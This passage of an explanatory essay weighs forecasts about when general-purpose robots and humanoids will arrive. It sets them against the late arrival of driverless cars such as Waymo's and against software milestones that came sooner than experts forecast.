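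Surveyed buyers and engineers are also optimistic. In research that the chipmaker Intel paid for, six in ten senior leaders and specialists expected their organisations to run fleets of robots within five years, but only four in ten had a formal plan for a workforce of humans and robots (Intel's *Six in 10 Leaders Bet Big on Robots* (2026)). Robotics and Automation News reports that 53.7% of surveyed engineers thought robots could achieve "high-level adaptive autonomy" within five years. It will be hard to judge in 2030 whether they were right, because people can disagree about what counts as "high-level".

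Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, have less reason to exaggerate. A group of 112 gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in an older copy of the site. The price condition is easy to meet, since Unitree already sells its G1 robot for $13,500. A robot could meet all the conditions and still be too unreliable for a factory.

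Another question had only 23 forecasters, who together estimated that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031 (Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024)). This looks much too high, since even Bank of America's forecasts imply only about 2.4 million humanoids for all purposes from 2026 to 2030, mostly for industry.

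Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, predicted in December 2025 that AI-controlled machines would automate "large sections" of factory work within five to ten years. Musk aims to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, but has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". Both Arm and Tesla would profit from a robot boom, so Musk's warning is more informative than his target. Bessemer Venture Partners would also profit, because it invests in robotics, but it still describes a wide gap between laboratory demonstrations and deployment.

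### Which disagreements are about facts

The table puts these dates in order. Many of them can be right together, because they refer to different milestones.

| Expected date | Milestone | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2029 | Human-level or superhuman AI | Leaders of AI companies |
| Before 2030 | A robot under $20,000 that learns from video (74% chance) | Metaculus |
| About 2030 | One car plant without production workers | Gartner |
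| 2030 to 2035 | Automation of large sections of factory work | Haas |
| About 2036 | A humanoid for general household chores | Jonas |
| 2047 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Grace and colleagues |
| 2050, if before 2100 | AGI for non-physical work | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
| 2116 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | Grace and colleagues |

The Metaculus and Jonas forecasts can both be right, because a company could sell a cheap robot that learns from video in 2029 and need seven more years to make it good at housework. Gartner's forecast is easier to meet than it sounds. One plant making a car designed for robots to assemble would be enough, even if nearly every other car plant still employed thousands of people.

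AI company leaders and the panel disagree mostly about facts. Both are forecasting broad ability at cognitive work, but their dates are about two decades apart. The dispute over humanoid sales in 2030 is also mostly about facts. Bank of America expects 1.2 million, more than twice the 500,000 or so that IDC and Smart Analytics Global expect. Epoch AI's higher range of 5 to 10 million assumes a sudden surge in demand, so it is not a rival forecast.

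In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, three professional forecasters raise two separate issues, how fast robots will improve and how soon there will be enough of them. Nathan Metzger calls it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids experimental because of their cost, speed and limited dexterity. Metzger and Saloky disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and we should know who was right within about four years. Yann Riviere notes that replacing 7 million jobs would take a great many robots. He and Metzger could both be right, because a robot can be good enough to replace a mover years before there are enough robots to replace most movers.

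### Driverless cars arrived late

Driverless cars are the best-known example of robots that arrived much later than their makers promised. The cars had already impressed people when companies made their boldest promises. In October 2015, a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else inside.

| Date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
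| December 2015 | Musk: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small robotaxi service in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |
| August 2016 | Ford: a ride service with no steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft's president, John Zimmer: most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021 |
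| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So the technology works, and the companies were mainly wrong about timing and scale.

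Waymo's driverless cars still fail in unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered an area closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued rides on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

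Waymo's half a million weekly rides are just under 1% of the US ride-hailing market, if Americans take around 60 million trips a week. The median expert on the forecasting panel predicted in 2025 that driverless cars would provide 20% of trips by 2030. To reach that share, driverless rides would have to double about every 11 months until the end of 2030. Zimmer had promised that driverless cars would provide more than half of Lyft's rides by 2021.

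Brooks, who doubts that video can teach robots dexterity, argues that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He draws this lesson partly from riding in Waymo cars, one of which left him at the wrong place, and more than 20 minutes with customer support did not help. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) reports that robotics leaders at Davos in January 2026 agreed that the core technical groundwork was largely complete, though in Brooks's view that groundwork would be easier than scaling up.

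### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts about AI software have mostly had the opposite record. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and people had solved one of them by then. The median expert gave a 60% chance, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. About a year later, OpenAI's agents solved another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. There is a dispute over who deserves credit for the method, but the forecast counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution.

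A 60% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. The timing is the surprising part. If the chance had been the same every year until 2040, it would have been

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6% a year,

and most experts probably thought the first year less likely than later ones. The researchers in the 2023 survey did worse. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, which would have been 2050.

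The same researchers expected it to take 17 years, until about 2040, before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new house. They thought AI would find this easier than solving a Millennium Prize problem, and so far they have been wrong about the order. Robots still have trouble connecting the cables inside a computer. The researchers also chose computer and mathematical work as the type of job most likely to be automated last, which now looks equally doubtful.

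In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 (QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025)).

Recent forecasts may have the same problem. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview came close to that on May 8, before the survey closed. The experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, it would reach eight hours about six months after the May result.

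However, forecasts about software have not always been too slow. Grace and colleagues found that researchers had moved their dates later for 15 of the 18 tasks that were also in a 2016 survey. Forecasts about AI's effects on jobs have often been too fast. The Pew Research Center asked experts about ten years in advance how AI and robotics would affect employment by 2025, and they were evenly split. US unemployment was only a little over 4% for most of 2025, so the pessimists were wrong about the date, although nearly all the experts were right to expect large advances in the technology.

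The market for ordinary factory robots has been more predictable. Tobe, in *Competing market research reports agree*, looked at 109 reports on the robot industry around 2015 and found that all of them forecast double-digit growth for most types of robot. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, expected industrial robot sales to grow by 15% a year for four years. This was slightly too low, as installations grew by 16.5% a year, from about 229,000 in 2014 to 422,000 in 2018. Growth then fell to about 4% a year until 2024. A forecast that extended the 2014–2018 trend to 2024 would have been nearly twice the number of robots installed that year.

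### Which record is the better guide to robots

Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. He adds that each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years. Driverless cars fit the first part fairly well, since Waymo reached half a million weekly rides about 11 years after the drive in Austin.

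The rule is harder to apply to robots that handle objects, because the result depends on which demonstration we count from. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley folded towels it had never seen before, at about 25 minutes each. Household laundry robots should have arrived by 2020 if we count from that demonstration, or should arrive in 2036 or later if we count from Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. The later date seems more sensible, because the Berkeley robot was far too slow to be useful and Figure's robots are at least close to a usable speed.

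Recent progress at the lower end of reliability has been much faster than one nine per decade. The success rate of Xiaomi's nut-loading robot rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, so its failure rate fell by about four-fifths. But early gains are usually the easiest, and this was one job at one station. No robot in the factory trials has yet been shown to sustain 99.9% across many different jobs.

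Factory robots also don't need to be as reliable as self-driving cars. If 0.1% of Waymo's rides ended in a serious mistake, there would be at least 500 a week, some of them fatal. A factory robot that failed as often would usually spoil a part or stop the line for a minute, so companies can put robots to work earlier than they could put cars on the road, with a person nearby to deal with failures. They can also test robots in a closed building, without needing a regulator's permission to use public streets.

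In other ways, self-driving cars were easier to develop than robots for manual work. Manufacturers already knew how to make cars by the million, while Tesla is still struggling to make a durable robot hand. Driving is also much the same job in every city, so one system can serve a very large market. Manual work includes thousands of different jobs, and a robot that can sort console covers may need weeks of preparation before it can fit a wiring harness.

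The software record is probably the better guide to when a robot will first do a task in a laboratory. Robots run on AI models, and their progress has also surprised experts, as when Physical Intelligence completed most of the Robot Olympics within months. But robots can't be copied like software. OpenAI could run 10,000 copies of an agent once it had one that worked and enough computers, while a company with one good robot has to build, install and repair the other 9,999.

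The driverless car record is therefore the better guide to large automated production, which depends on robots doing a great deal of work and not just on the first success. It suggests that the robots people saw in 2025 and 2026 will be in routine use around the mid-2030s, perhaps a few years earlier in factories and later in homes. That is near the end of Haas's range and later than Gartner's date for a car plant without workers. Hyundai's plant in Georgia should provide an early check. If its humanoids are fitting wiring and interiors without supervision by 2030, Brooks's rule will have been too slow for factories.
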